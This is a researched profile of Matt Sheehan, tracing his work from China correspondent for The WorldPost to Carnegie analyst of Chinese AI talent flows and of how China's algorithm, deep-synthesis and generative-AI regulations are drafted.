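# Matt Sheehan: from China correspondent to analyst of Chinese AI policy

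## Who is Matt Sheehan, and how did he become a China correspondent?

Matt Sheehan is an American researcher and writer who studies how China develops and regulates artificial intelligence. He is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington. Sheehan writes on his homepage, *About Matt*, that China was the first country to introduce detailed, binding rules on AI applications. Officials draft those rules in Chinese, and few outsiders read them. Much of Sheehan's work consists of reading the documents and explaining them to people who can't read them.

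Sheehan came to the subject through journalism. According to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Matt Sheehan*, he lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016 and was the first China correspondent for The WorldPost, an international-affairs publication with ties to The Huffington Post. He later joined MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank on China's economy, politics, technology and energy. He gave the fullest account of his years in China in an interview on Rich Robinson's podcast *At the Speed of China* in about 2021. He is the only source for much of what happened before 2014, and he was recalling events up to thirteen years old.

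### From a summer camp to a television station

Sheehan went to school in Palo Alto and studied international relations at Stanford, but he took no interest in the Silicon Valley around him. He deleted his Facebook account and describes his younger self as a kind of Luddite. He first went to China more or less by chance. In the summer of 2008, halfway through his degree, he got a job as a counsellor at an academic camp in Beijing and arrived about six weeks before the Olympics. By his own account, he had heard of Mao Zedong, Tiananmen Square and the "factory of the world", and knew nothing else about the country. While waiting in Shanghai for his flight home, he decided to come back as soon as he could. He took two quarters of Chinese in his final year. Teaching English was the only way into China he knew of, so in 2010 he took a teaching job in Xi'an, a large inland city.

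The job was light, and he spent his free time studying the language and history. He also watched the building boom that followed the financial crisis, as crews tore down much of Xi'an and put up miles of housing towers on its edges, and began to wonder whether it was a housing bubble. He remembers that year fondly, partly because he was reading only books and a handful of blogs and had not yet absorbed other people's ideas of what China is.

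After a year of language study at Beijing Foreign Studies University, Sheehan went to work for a Chinese television station he does not name. It broadcast news about China in English by satellite. Managers assured foreign hosts and Chinese staff that it was nothing like state television, but Sheehan soon concluded that it was exactly the same. The head of the station, who had spent perhaps fifteen years in America, had told him there were no restrictions. But Sheehan had his own programme, and its producer and the middle manager above the producer told him openly which subjects he could not cover.

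Sheehan went and asked him. The boss said he had no idea what was going on and promised to get to the bottom of it. Sheehan did not believe him. Everyone below the boss agreed so exactly on what was off limits that Sheehan inferred the orders came from him, though we have only Sheehan's account. He then asked his producer, a friend, how the boss could lie to his face when both of them knew it was a lie. If everyone knows, the producer replied, "Isn't that kind of like telling the truth?" The boss now knew that Sheehan was unhappy, and Sheehan knew that the restrictions would stay. If the boss had admitted to them aloud, he would have lost face and could not have taken the words back. Sheehan wanted to have the argument anyway, and he eventually left over disputes like this one. He thinks he could learn this lesson only by being inside the institution and running up against it, not from a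 book or even as a reporter.

Sheehan spent the last six months or so of his visa hitchhiking around central China in search of stories. The one that drew attention was a fight between China Eastern Airlines staff and passengers at an airport after a long delay. Sheehan filmed an employee trying to throw a stool, and the video, the first he had ever taken on a smartphone, spread across the Chinese internet. The airline took him and his roommate to a lavish dinner, where nobody mentioned the video for two hours. Then the hosts gently asked whether he might take it down, and gave the two of them about $500 in flight credit regardless of his decision. Sheehan left the video up and planned to spend the credit, but his roommate told him he couldn't. He had no legal obligation to the airline, but using the credit would mean accepting a relationship with it and any obligations that might follow.

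He dates the fight to 2012. That date is hard to reconcile with a full year each of teaching, study and television starting in 2010, so at least one of them probably lasted less than a year.

### One job, two outlets

By the end of his freelancing, Sheehan had published about five pieces on China and translated a few others. He jokes that this portfolio was barely enough to "trick the Huffington Post into thinking that I was a journalist". Someone had recommended him to the American online news site, which was expanding abroad, and in 2013 it hired him as its first China correspondent.

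Other sources describe the job differently. Noema's author page *Matt Sheehan* lists him as China correspondent for The WorldPost from 2014 to 2016, while China-US Focus's profile *Matt Sheehan* mentions only The Huffington Post. The two descriptions are compatible because The WorldPost was a joint project of The Huffington Post and the Berggruen Institute on Governance, a policy think tank. They formed a partnership in 2013 to start a site on world affairs, with Huffington Post journalists doing the reporting and the institute providing the opinion pieces. The Huffington Post and the Berggruen Institute (2014) announced The WorldPost on 9 January 2014, and it replaced The Huffington Post's own World section, as the Vancouver Observer reported. A reporter hired by The Huffington Post would thus publish in The WorldPost. ChinaFile (2015), a partner site, listed Sheehan as covering China for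 both.

On 4 November 2013, Capital New York reported in *As part of the forthcoming WorldPost launch, HuffPost is putting two sets* (2013) that WorldPost had found correspondents for Beirut and Cairo but was still looking for one in China. If Sheehan is right that he was hired in 2013, he got the job in the last eight weeks of that year, just before WorldPost launched.

### The visa

Sheehan could not start work in China without a journalist's visa, and The Huffington Post was poorly placed to get him one. China gives J-1 visas to resident foreign journalists, who stay for more than six months, and J-2 visas to visiting ones, who stay for less. PEN America's *Darkened Screen* (2016) traces this division to a decree the government issued in January 1990, after foreign coverage of the Tiananmen Square killings. A news organisation needs a permanent office in China to sponsor a J-1, and the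 government does not let every organisation open one, as China Law & Policy noted in *Forced Departure of American Journalist Megha Rajagopalan* (2018).

The Huffington Post had no journalist in China and no existing visa to pass on. It was also published only online. According to Sheehan, China had never given a journalist visa to an online-only publication, and officials didn't want to make an exception because every other website would then ask for its own correspondent.

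The timing was also bad. The New York Times and Bloomberg had published investigations into the wealth of Chinese leaders' relatives. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China reported in its *Survey on Visa Issues, March 17, 2014* (2014) that at the end of 2013 the authorities held back press cards and visas for all the foreign staff of both organisations until the last possible moment. One Times reporter had to leave the country in January 2014 because officials had not processed an application he filed in June 2013.

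The Huffington Post did have connections. Sheehan says they were good enough that officials wanted to let him in, though he doesn't explain how they came about. Part of the explanation may be that Arianna Huffington, the site's founder, had met Xi Jinping on a trip to Beijing that autumn, as Capital New York reported. The officials could not formally give Sheehan a J-1, so they issued him a J-2, the kind of visa a reporter might get to cover the Olympics, and told him to "treat it like a J1 Visa". Like the arrangement at the television station, this one was informal but understood by everyone involved.

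All this took about seven months, and for nearly all of that time he heard nothing and did not know whether he would get a visa. Most correspondents got theirs faster. In the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's *Visa Survey 2014 Findings* (2015), embassies approved 94 percent of applications for existing posts within three months. His post was new, though, so the comparison is only rough.

A J-2 visa was also an insecure basis for a posting. In 2018 Megha Rajagopalan, who reported from Beijing for BuzzFeed News, also an online outlet, had to leave when the authorities refused her a new visa. Press-freedom advocates suspected that she was being punished for her reporting. The government replied that she had never been a resident correspondent, according to the South China Morning Post article *US 'deeply concerned' after China denies BuzzFeed reporter visa*. This does not seem to have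 happened to Sheehan, but officials could have said that he was never a resident correspondent either.

### A China correspondent in Palo Alto

Sheehan spent the seven months back in California as a China correspondent who couldn't yet report from China. He looked for Chinese stories nearby and found plenty, interviewing Chinese engineers and founders in Silicon Valley. He also came across Hollywood's dealings with China, Chinese buyers of Californian property and the growing number of Chinese students, but technology was the largest of these connections. When his visa came through, he continued these stories in China, where he interviewed people he had met in the Bay Area who had since returned home to start companies.

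Sheehan avoided social media as a student, and technology companies and gadgets had never attracted him. He says the culture, politics and economics around them drew him to write about technology. He later used the same material in a book on China and California.

### Reporting alone

In Beijing, Sheehan was what he calls a one-person bureau, with no assistant, no translator and no editor in the country. He also had no contacts high in the government or the Communist Party, and he knew he would not be investigating the wealth of leaders' families, the kind of work that had got The New York Times and Bloomberg into trouble. He would pick something that mattered in Chinese life and that Americans did not understand, put himself in the middle of it and see what happened.

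Just before the lunar new year of 2015, Sheehan wrote "39 Hours Inside the Biggest Human Migration on Earth", which Noema now hosts, about the holiday period when people leave China's cities to join their families. The article follows train T177 for 1,998 miles from Beijing to Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Sheehan and a photographer travelled cheaply in carriage 17, in the hard seats, the lowest class, where people without seats slept in the aisles and sinks. He talked to whoever was near. Liu Changbao, a 42-year-old labourer whose luggage was two cups of instant noodles and a pack of cigarettes, was heading away from home to get ahead of the post-holiday rush for jobs.

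In one scene, set on a train, a dentist from China's Han majority warned Sheehan about Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people of Xinjiang. That evening Zulpikhar, a young Uyghur train attendant, borrowed a passenger's guitar and charmed the carriage with Uyghur songs. Half an hour later his manager brought him back, along with a video camera, and had him perform again while a Uyghur woman from another carriage danced. A few minutes after that, Zulpikhar came back down the aisle collecting rubbish. Sheehan notes that the repeat performance resembled the government's slogans about ethnic unity.

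*Memories Of Torture And Hope For Redemption In A Chinese Village*, published in The WorldPost in November 2015, is much darker and closer to policy analysis. In December 2008, someone shot dead a village official in Shanxi province, days before an election. The police, under pressure to find the killer, settled on Liu Renwang, a former coal miner whose brother had been running against the victim. Liu told Sheehan that officers hung him by handcuffs from a heating pipe, shut him in a metal cage and poured boiling water on his head. The officers stopped after 57 days and more than a dozen contradictory confessions. A court gave Liu a deferred death sentence. He spent five years in jail before his lawyer used a new rule against evidence from torture to get the confessions thrown out, and he was released on 27 December 2013.

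The case was already known when Sheehan took it up. Liu had asked a local artist to draw what the police did to him, and the pictures had caught the Chinese public's attention, according to *Drawings depict alleged torture*, a report that MCLC circulated. Sheehan went to the village and checked what he could. The county police and both of Liu's lawyers declined to talk to him, but he found a 2008 blog post in which the first lawyer described being unable to see his client.

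He then used the case to ask what Xi Jinping's legal reforms amounted to. He concluded that Xi wanted fair, predictable courts for ordinary people accused of ordinary crimes, but no tolerance for activists who challenged the Party. Sheehan doubted that a government could police interrogation rooms in distant villages while it silenced the people who might report on them. The evidence he cites mostly supports this doubt. Human Rights Watch looked at 432 verdicts that mentioned allegations of torture and found no acquittals. Sheehan also acknowledges that Liu credited the reforms with his release, though two years later Liu was still waiting for compensation.

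Sheehan also wrote about technology policy in these months. Noema lists pieces of his from December 2015 on "cyber sovereignty", the doctrine Chinese censors use to justify closing off the country's internet, and on the government's hopes that mass innovation would make the country richer.

The WorldPost's *Twin Ambitions*, from January 2016, returns to family life with the story of Ding Xuanyu and Ding Xuancheng, twins in Beijing. (Sheehan's homepage now puts them in "rural China", which the article contradicts.) Xuanyu, or Richard, was preparing for the *gaokao*, the two-day exam that by itself decides admission to Chinese universities. On weekdays he was in class or studying from 8 a.m. to 11:25 p.m. Xuancheng, or Frank, had applied to ten American universities and had a consultant to help him understand what a personal statement was. Frank's tuition might be $45,000 a year, compared with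 about $750 for Richard's. Frank wanted to combine old and new styles of clothing from China and Europe. Richard felt he owed something to his country and worried that "if everyone just goes to America, China will never truly develop".

Their mother, an executive at a state-owned bank, was willing to pay the difference because she had been a visiting scholar at Stanford in 2013 and had admired the freedom there. Sheehan had started collecting stories like hers in Palo Alto while he waited for his visa, and later in 2016 he moved back to the Bay Area to look for more.

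## How did he move from journalism to research on Chinese AI?

Sheehan moved back to write a book about the ties between China and California. For a few years he took almost any work that connected the two places. He told Robinson that he gave tours of Stanford in Mandarin to wealthy Chinese tourists, made "goofy" videos about California culture for viewers in China, and worked with venture capitalists who did deals across the Pacific. Chinese investment in Silicon Valley was taking off, and so many Chinese students had enrolled at American public universities that some Californians had begun to object.

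### *The Transpacific Experiment*

*The Transpacific Experiment* came out in August 2019. In *China and California*, an Asia Society interview from that month, Sheehan called these ties "the largest experiment we've ever run in grassroots superpower diplomacy". He argued that Americans had for decades dealt with China at a distance, through presidents, diplomats and companies with factories there, but that Chinese students, home buyers and investors began arriving in person after the financial crisis because American universities and cities needed money and China had plenty of it.

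Sheehan follows six areas: higher education, technology, Hollywood, green investment, real estate and local politics. He finds a similar pattern in each. Californians wanted the money and had high hopes for what else it would bring, such as Chinese students taking American values home. Then neighbours and classmates began to ask why there were so many newcomers. Washington began treating the complaints as national security issues, and the exchanges cooled. In Sheehan's view, the federal government exercised almost no oversight from 2012 to 2016, but by 2019 it was treating even home purchases as part of a Chinese master plan. He saw problems with both approaches and wanted people in Washington and California to talk to each other more.

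One chapter is about Rex Parris, the Republican mayor of a struggling city in Los Angeles County, who courted the Chinese electric vehicle company BYD to build a factory there. "We're the ones who need the jobs," Parris said. His political opponents suggested that he was letting in the Red Army. Another chapter follows Tim Lin, who graduated from a university in California and founded College Daily, a popular account for students abroad on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Sheehan uses Lin's story to describe the dispute over Chinese students on American campuses, and points out that their fees subsidised local students when the state cut funding.

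The reviewer in *Booklist* (2019), published by The World of Chinese, a magazine Sheehan had written for, enjoyed the people in the book and especially the chapter on Parris, but complained that Sheehan never answers his own question of whether Americans should choose "messy engagement or take the moral high ground". Another review, *People's Republic of California*, also praises the Parris chapter and regrets the lack of "principled solutions". Its reviewer thought Sheehan too kind to College Daily, whose journalistic practices The New Yorker had questioned. Sheehan argues in the book that it was too early to calculate the costs and benefits precisely. That is reasonable for the whole relationship between China and California, but some parts were easier to measure, and he was already measuring one of them.

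The book also has a passage on AI, which the newsletter Sinocism published as *Excerpt from The Transpacific Experiment*. Sheehan argues that it makes no sense to ask which country "leads in AI" as a whole, and instead compares the United States and China on researchers, data, chips, companies and government policy. He ends by asking, without answering, what would happen if the two countries raced to build machines that people might not know how to control, and whether Americans would be safer walling off their discoveries or talking to China about safety.

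### Kai-Fu Lee and the data question

By then, Sheehan had also worked on *AI Superpowers*, which Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, published in September 2018. Asia Society's *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Made in China 2025' Policy* (2019), a note to a talk Sheehan gave at Stanford, calls him a "collaborator" on the book. His specific contribution is not on record.

According to Pressman and Chandler's summary of the book in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (2018), Lee predicted that China would overtake the United States in AI within a decade and that smaller countries would have to align with one or the other. Sheehan explained the reasoning to Robinson. The great recent advance in AI was deep learning, in which a program learns from a huge number of past examples, such as what a million people bought online, to predict the next case. Lee thought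 that the main discovery had already been made and that the remaining work was to apply it to one business after another. Chinese companies were good at that, and they had hundreds of millions of users to supply the examples. Lee compared data to oil and called China "the new Saudi Arabia", a comparison that researchers at Georgetown University's CSET question in *Messier than Oil*.

Sheehan said in 2021 that the argument depended on whether research had levelled off. If it had, China's strength in applications would count for more than America's lead in research, but bigger discoveries would favour America. He did not choose between the two possibilities. ChatGPT set off a worldwide boom the following year, so Lee seems to have declared the age of discovery over too soon.

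On data Sheehan was firmer. In July 2019, in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), he argued that data has five dimensions and that China is not ahead on all of them:

- **Quantity** is the amount of data. China has more people, but American companies have users all over the world. WeChat had 1.1 billion users at the time and Facebook had 2.3 billion.
- **Depth** is how many sides of a person's life the data covers. Chinese companies did better here because people in Chinese cities used their phones to order meals, rent bicycles and book appointments.
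- **Quality** covers both accuracy and storage in a consistent form that a computer can read. Sheehan gave the advantage to the United States, where hospitals and companies had digitised far more of their records.
- **Diversity** is the range of people and situations in the data. American companies again gained from their foreign users.
- **Access** is whether companies and officials can get at the data. Chinese cities shared footage from street cameras with private firms, and the police worked with face-recognition companies, including to track the Uyghurs.

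The South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* rates China and the United States as tied on data quantity, with China ahead on depth and access and the United States ahead on quality and diversity.

Face recognition shows why the dimensions matter separately. Suppose a Chinese company trains a system on a billion Chinese faces. It has a huge quantity of data and, thanks to the cameras, excellent access to more. The system will be very good at telling Chinese faces apart, so it will work well in a Chinese city. If the company then sells it in Ethiopia or Norway, it may do badly, because it has had little chance to learn which features distinguish people there. A much smaller collection of Ethiopian faces might improve its performance in Ethiopia more than another billion Chinese faces would. Diversity can also work in China's favour. Chinese companies have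 detailed spending records for both rich people in Shanghai and poor farmers in Guizhou, and Sheehan thought this might help them in countries such as Indonesia and India.

He admitted that his verdicts were "relatively subjective" and asked readers for ways to measure each dimension. The article therefore refutes the claim that more people means better AI more convincingly than it establishes which country was ahead. Others were making the same case. A month earlier, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, had warned that talk of data as oil could frighten American politicians away from privacy laws. Sheehan later told Robinson that he would accept slightly worse algorithms if limits on data collection made American society more stable.

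At the end of the article he noted that some AI systems had begun to generate their own training data through simulation. If that approach spread, he wrote, user data would matter less, and chips and researchers would matter more.

### Counting researchers

Sheehan wrote this for MacroPolo, which preferred short pieces and interactive charts to long reports. He had begun there as a nonresident fellow. China-US Focus listed him as one in June 2018, when he was already asking who would lose if the United States admitted fewer Chinese graduate students. That October, *Announcing the 2018 Shortlist* (Grace, 2018) named him one of five candidates for the first Young China Watcher of the Year award. He was still nonresident in January 2019, but by that summer he was a fellow, and according to his homepage he led MacroPolo's research on Chinese technology.

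Researchers are easier to count than data because they publish under their own names. Sheehan first tried to count them in May 2019, in MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts*, using papers from NeurIPS, which many in the field consider the top AI conference. He estimated that about a quarter of authors at the 2018 meeting, excluding those of the most elite papers, were born in China. Among those born in China who had finished graduate school in the United States, 11 of 14, or 78 percent, worked for American institutions. Sheehan gave that figure a margin of error of 22 points either way.

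The Global AI Talent Tracker, which he made with Ishan Banerjee and released in June 2020, was a larger version of the same exercise. They took a random sample of 675 authors of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019 and looked up where each had done an undergraduate degree, gone to graduate school and found work. They called these authors "top-tier", or roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers, which is close to the conference's acceptance rate of 21.6 percent. Many researchers never submit to NeurIPS, however, so those it accepts are not quite the top fifth of the field.

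China produced more of these authors than any other country. About 29 percent had an undergraduate degree from China, compared with 20 percent from the United States. Yet 59 percent worked or studied at American institutions and only 11 percent at Chinese ones. Sheehan attributed the gap to migration in *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), the MacroPolo article that launched the Tracker. About 56 percent of the researchers from China were living in the United States and 34 percent in China. Of those who had finished graduate school in America, 88 percent had stayed to work there.

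He then used the data to test proposals like the one from members of Congress to ban visas for Chinese graduate students in science and technology. If the government sent home only the Chinese students, the United States would lose 32 percent of its top-tier AI students, and the number in China would more than triple. If it expelled everyone who had come from China, including working researchers, the United States would lose 29 percent of its top-tier researchers and two-thirds of its lead over China. Its share of the world's total would fall from 59 percent to about 42 percent, and China's would rise from 11 percent to 28 percent. These are upper estimates because Sheehan assumed that everyone affected would return to their country of origin, when some would surely move to Canada or Britain.

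Sheehan had listed several of the method's other weaknesses in 2019. It covered only one conference, NeurIPS. It used undergraduate degrees to determine origin, so someone who grew up in China and went to college in America counted as American. He also assigned institutions to the country of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counted as working for an American institution. The data could also lag behind events, since most of the people in it had chosen where to live before relations between the two countries soured.

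### Did they stay?

MacroPolo repeated the study after Sheehan left. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covers authors at NeurIPS 2022. MacroPolo had closed by March 2026, when The Economist applied the same method to the 2025 conference.

| Share of top-tier researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an undergraduate degree from China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| Working or studying at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
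| Working or studying at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Of those with a Chinese degree, share in China | 34% | 58% | 68% |

By 2022 the two countries' shares were almost exactly what they would have been under Sheehan's harshest hypothetical, though there had been no mass expulsion. More of the authors came from China, and a larger proportion of them stayed there. The second change mattered more, because if only a third had stayed, as in 2019, Chinese institutions would have had about 16 percent of the total in 2022 instead of 28.

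American research did not shrink in those years. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, up from 1,428, and 42 percent of the larger number is more than 59 percent of the smaller. American institutions also came to rely more on researchers from China, who made up 27 percent of their top-tier staff and students in 2019 and 38 percent in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Researchers in general were moving less, though. MacroPolo found that 42 percent worked outside their home country in 2022, a fall of 13 points. (That implies 55 percent for 2019, while Sheehan's original article gives 53.)

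NeurIPS has probably become a worse measure over time. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while America's best researchers increasingly work at companies that keep their results secret. Both would make China look stronger in the table than it is.

At Carnegie, Sheehan tracked the same researchers over time, which none of these surveys does. The original sample contained 100 researchers from China who were at American institutions in 2019. For *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked up where they were six years later. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The 87 had stayed through the pandemic, long visa delays and a series of prosecutions of Chinese scientists, many of which collapsed.

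This is good evidence that the United States keeps the researchers it already has, but it doesn't show how many still want to come. Sheehan and Zhuang think that more of the best students now stay in China from the start, which fits the table. Newer graduates may also be more willing to leave. The Economist found that among Chinese authors at NeurIPS with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025.

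### Which ties to keep

Well before the follow-up, when the Paulson Institute (2020) announced the Tracker, Sheehan said, "That advantage will disappear if the US begins closing its doors." A year later he told Robinson that the government should judge each kind of tie with China by whether it helped or harmed American innovation. He called elite AI researchers who came to study "an overwhelming win for the US" and wanted to keep them coming. He saw little benefit in letting Chinese companies buy American chip start-ups and would block those purchases.

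He had far more evidence for the first recommendation than for the second, for which he gave no figures. Even his evidence on researchers is limited, because the Tracker counts them but can't measure what they know or take with them. One of the ten who went back, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that analysts like Sheehan consider the risk of espionage far smaller than the benefits of hiring Chinese researchers. The article calls the fear of theft "not unfounded", but its example is a hacker who broke into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023, and keeping out Chinese students would not have prevented that.

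When Sheehan spoke to Robinson in the summer of 2021, he still said he worked at MacroPolo, but the episode notes already list him as a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment.

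## What has he found about how China makes its AI rules?

Sheehan joined Carnegie's Asia Program around the middle of 2021. The move was well timed, because that August the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet, published a draft of the country's first binding rules on algorithms. The Wire China's *Matt Sheehan on How China Is Shaping Its AI World* (2023) still introduces him as a fellow, not yet a senior fellow.

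His best-known work there is *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), the first of three papers he planned about where the rules come from. Sheehan thought foreigners tended to pay too little attention to what the rules required and who had come up with the requirements. Some dismissed the rules as meaningless because Xi Jinping and the Communist Party can ignore their own laws. Others used them as a political prop, as when Senator Chuck Schumer warned that America could not let its rival "write the rules of the road" for AI.

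Sheehan starts with a finished regulation, splits it into its terms, concepts and requirements, and looks for earlier traces of each in Chinese newspapers, academic work, company reports and party documents. Unusual terms are the easiest to follow. For the second paper, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), he also read a technical committee's slides and the user manual for a government website, and talked to people who had advised on the drafts.

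### Three regulations and a registry

The regulation on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, but it grew out of a much older dispute over a news app. ByteDance, which later created TikTok, ran an app called Toutiao that used an algorithm to pick stories for each reader. In December 2016 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. The People's Daily, the party's newspaper, replied that algorithms made editors-in-chief more necessary than ever. As Sheehan explains it, the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but now an algorithm was choosing the stories. In April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The regulation requires platforms to spread "positive energy" and to adjust their lists of hot topics by hand. It also lets users turn recommendations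 off and bans unreasonable price discrimination.

The second regulation, in force since January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", which is text, images, sound and video that software generates or alters. Providers must label anything that might mislead the public and remind users to get a person's consent before editing that person's face or voice. The third covers generative AI such as chatbots. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required training data and answers to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot maker could guarantee. The final version came out in July, shortly after Sheehan's first paper, and was much less strict.

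All three regulations require companies to file with the algorithm registry, which Sheehan considers the most consequential part of the first two. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file the algorithm's name, type and purpose, along with a security assessment, within ten working days of launch. The CAC publishes a short version of each filing. Sheehan found from screenshots in the registry's user manual that companies also had to list the datasets they had trained on and say whether the data included biometric details. Some companies filed more than five times for a single app, once for each algorithm.

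Officials did not always understand what they received. The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance's representatives had to explain their algorithms to the CAC with metaphors. In 2023 the registry went from a system for keeping records to something close to a licensing system, without any explicit change to the registration process. The CAC withheld its acceptance of a chatbot until it was satisfied that the model was safe. That October a standards body drafted specific tests. Objectionable material had to make up less than 4 percent of each training dataset, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable.

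Sheehan found two possible origins for the registry. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, called for one in 2016 after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Later, while the CAC was consulting experts on the recommendation rules, one of them pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its own agencies use. That directory helps citizens check on their government, whereas the Chinese registry gives citizens a little information about companies and the government much more.

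### The policy funnel

Sheehan draws the process as a funnel with four layers. The top layer is "real-world roots", where a new technology, business model or social change creates a problem, and economic and political conditions limit what officials can do about it. The second is "Xi Jinping and CCP ideology", where Xi's priorities and the Chinese Communist Party's worldview determine whether the change counts as a problem, and what kind. The third is the "world of ideas", where scholars, journalists, engineers and corporate lobbyists argue over solutions. The last is the "party and state bureaucracies", where ministries compete for influence and one of them, so far the Cyberspace Administration of China, writes the text. Sheehan adds that proposals often "pinball" between the layers, and that most of the activity on AI rules has been in the last two.

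### From a face swap to a regulation

The deep synthesis rules show how this works. In February 2019 an internet user known as Face Change Bro posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced the face of the actress Athena Chu with that of Yang Mi, another famous actress. The clip went viral, and viewers argued about copyright and actors' incomes. He took it down and apologised within two days. In April a subcommittee of the legislature, which was already revising the civil code, added a ban on using information technology to fake a person's likeness. It said that "some ministries" had asked it to deal with face-swapping.

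To learn about the technology, the CAC had an industry alliance set up a technical committee in early 2019. The committee held workshops with companies and academics and later collected software for making and detecting deepfakes, or realistic AI forgeries. That August, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and the press warned about privacy and misinformation. In November, the CAC issued rules that banned "fake news" made with deep learning and required labels on false video and audio. Sheehan considers the rules rushed and their scope vague. In December 2020, the party's Central Committee put deepfakes on a long list of subjects that needed regulation.

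In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, which owns WeChat, argued in a report that "deepfake" was an unscientific term that stigmatised a useful technology. It proposed "deep synthesis" instead and described the technology's uses in entertainment, education and health care. Sheehan found that the phrase had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report. In January 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) used it for its draft regulation.

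Tencent's report may have led to broader rules than the company wanted. Regulators had worried mainly about swapped faces, and the report showed them what else the technology could do. The regulators' definition also covered AI-written text and image enhancement, though Sheehan acknowledges that they may have planned this anyway.

The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, some of whom write parts of it. It sends a draft to its bureaus, then to the other ministries, then to the public, and then to the ministries again. The CAC finished the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, and the CAC soon decided it needed new rules.

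Journalists had a clearer effect on the recommendation rules. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published a long investigation of food delivery workers, who ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet deadlines set by algorithms. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. The CAC's draft the following August included protections for these workers, and advisers on the regulation told Sheehan that the article was the reason. In 2022 an engineering manager at one of the delivery companies told him that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. The government became no more tolerant of the workers' own protests, and police often detained strike leaders.

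### How much comes from Xi?

Sheehan thinks Xi micromanages some important decisions in China, but fewer than many foreigners assume. Xi gave feedback on the plan to crack down on private tutoring, for instance, and decided to cancel the stock market listing of Ant Group, a finance company affiliated with Alibaba. But state media have not described him as directing the AI rules, as they often do in other areas, and the rules lack the uncompromising approach that Sheehan associates with his interventions. Many of their provisions can also be traced to other sources. In Sheehan's view, Xi sets the "direction of travel" and no one will approve a rule that contradicts his stated wishes.

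Sheehan's account is convincing on the worker protections, because people involved in the drafting confirmed where they came from. It is less convincing on the term "deep synthesis", since he could not discover how it got into the draft. Most of the process happens behind closed doors, so the lack of state media reports about Xi's involvement is only modest evidence that he stayed out of it. Even in Sheehan's account, the top of the party did a good deal. The People's Daily led the attack on Toutiao, and the Central Committee called for rules on both subjects. Outsiders mostly influenced the content of regulations that the leadership already wanted.

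The funnel also rests on very few cases. Sheehan traced two regulations in detail. The same agency wrote both at about the same time to control online content, and both became law. He did not trace proposals that failed, so the model can't explain why some ideas become rules and others don't. And if a proposal can move between the layers in any order, it is hard to imagine a regulation that would not fit the model.

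Sheehan's predictions are a better test. In 2023 he expected a national AI law and thought a draft might come that year or in 2024. The government delayed it, as Singer and Sheehan (2025) report in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. He also thought the CAC might lose some of its lead to the science and industry ministries. The CAC did gain a rival, but it was the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, which he had not singled out in 2023.

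### Between control and growth

Sheehan wrote the 2025 paper with Scott Singer, a colleague at Carnegie, and the two explain the delay as part of a cycle. When Chinese leaders think the country is behind in technology, they loosen the rules to help companies grow. When they feel strong, they tighten them. The state of the economy pushes policy in the same way, because a government can afford to hurt its companies in a boom. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

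| Period | View of China's AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US, or ahead in places | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Fines and investigations of tech companies; first two algorithm regulations |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI |
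| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | Competitive again, after DeepSeek | Weak; venture capital for AI start-ups down by almost half in early 2025 | Mixed |

Their best evidence is what happened to the generative AI rules. Scholars held roundtables to criticise the April 2023 draft, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly against it. The draft required companies to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. The final version only required them to take "effective measures" to improve those qualities, as ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* recounts. The planning agency signed it second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. The CAC also began accepting chatbots and similar services into the registry more quickly, with 238 filings in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. However, the draft's original requirement was close to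 impossible to meet, so officials might have had to give way in any period.

The economic half of the theory fits the evidence less well. Singer and Sheehan write that technological confidence and the economy moved together until 2025. But by their own account, growth was healthy in the first period, when China still saw itself as catching up and policy was permissive. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth was even lower than in 2022. Confidence in technology explains both periods better than growth does.

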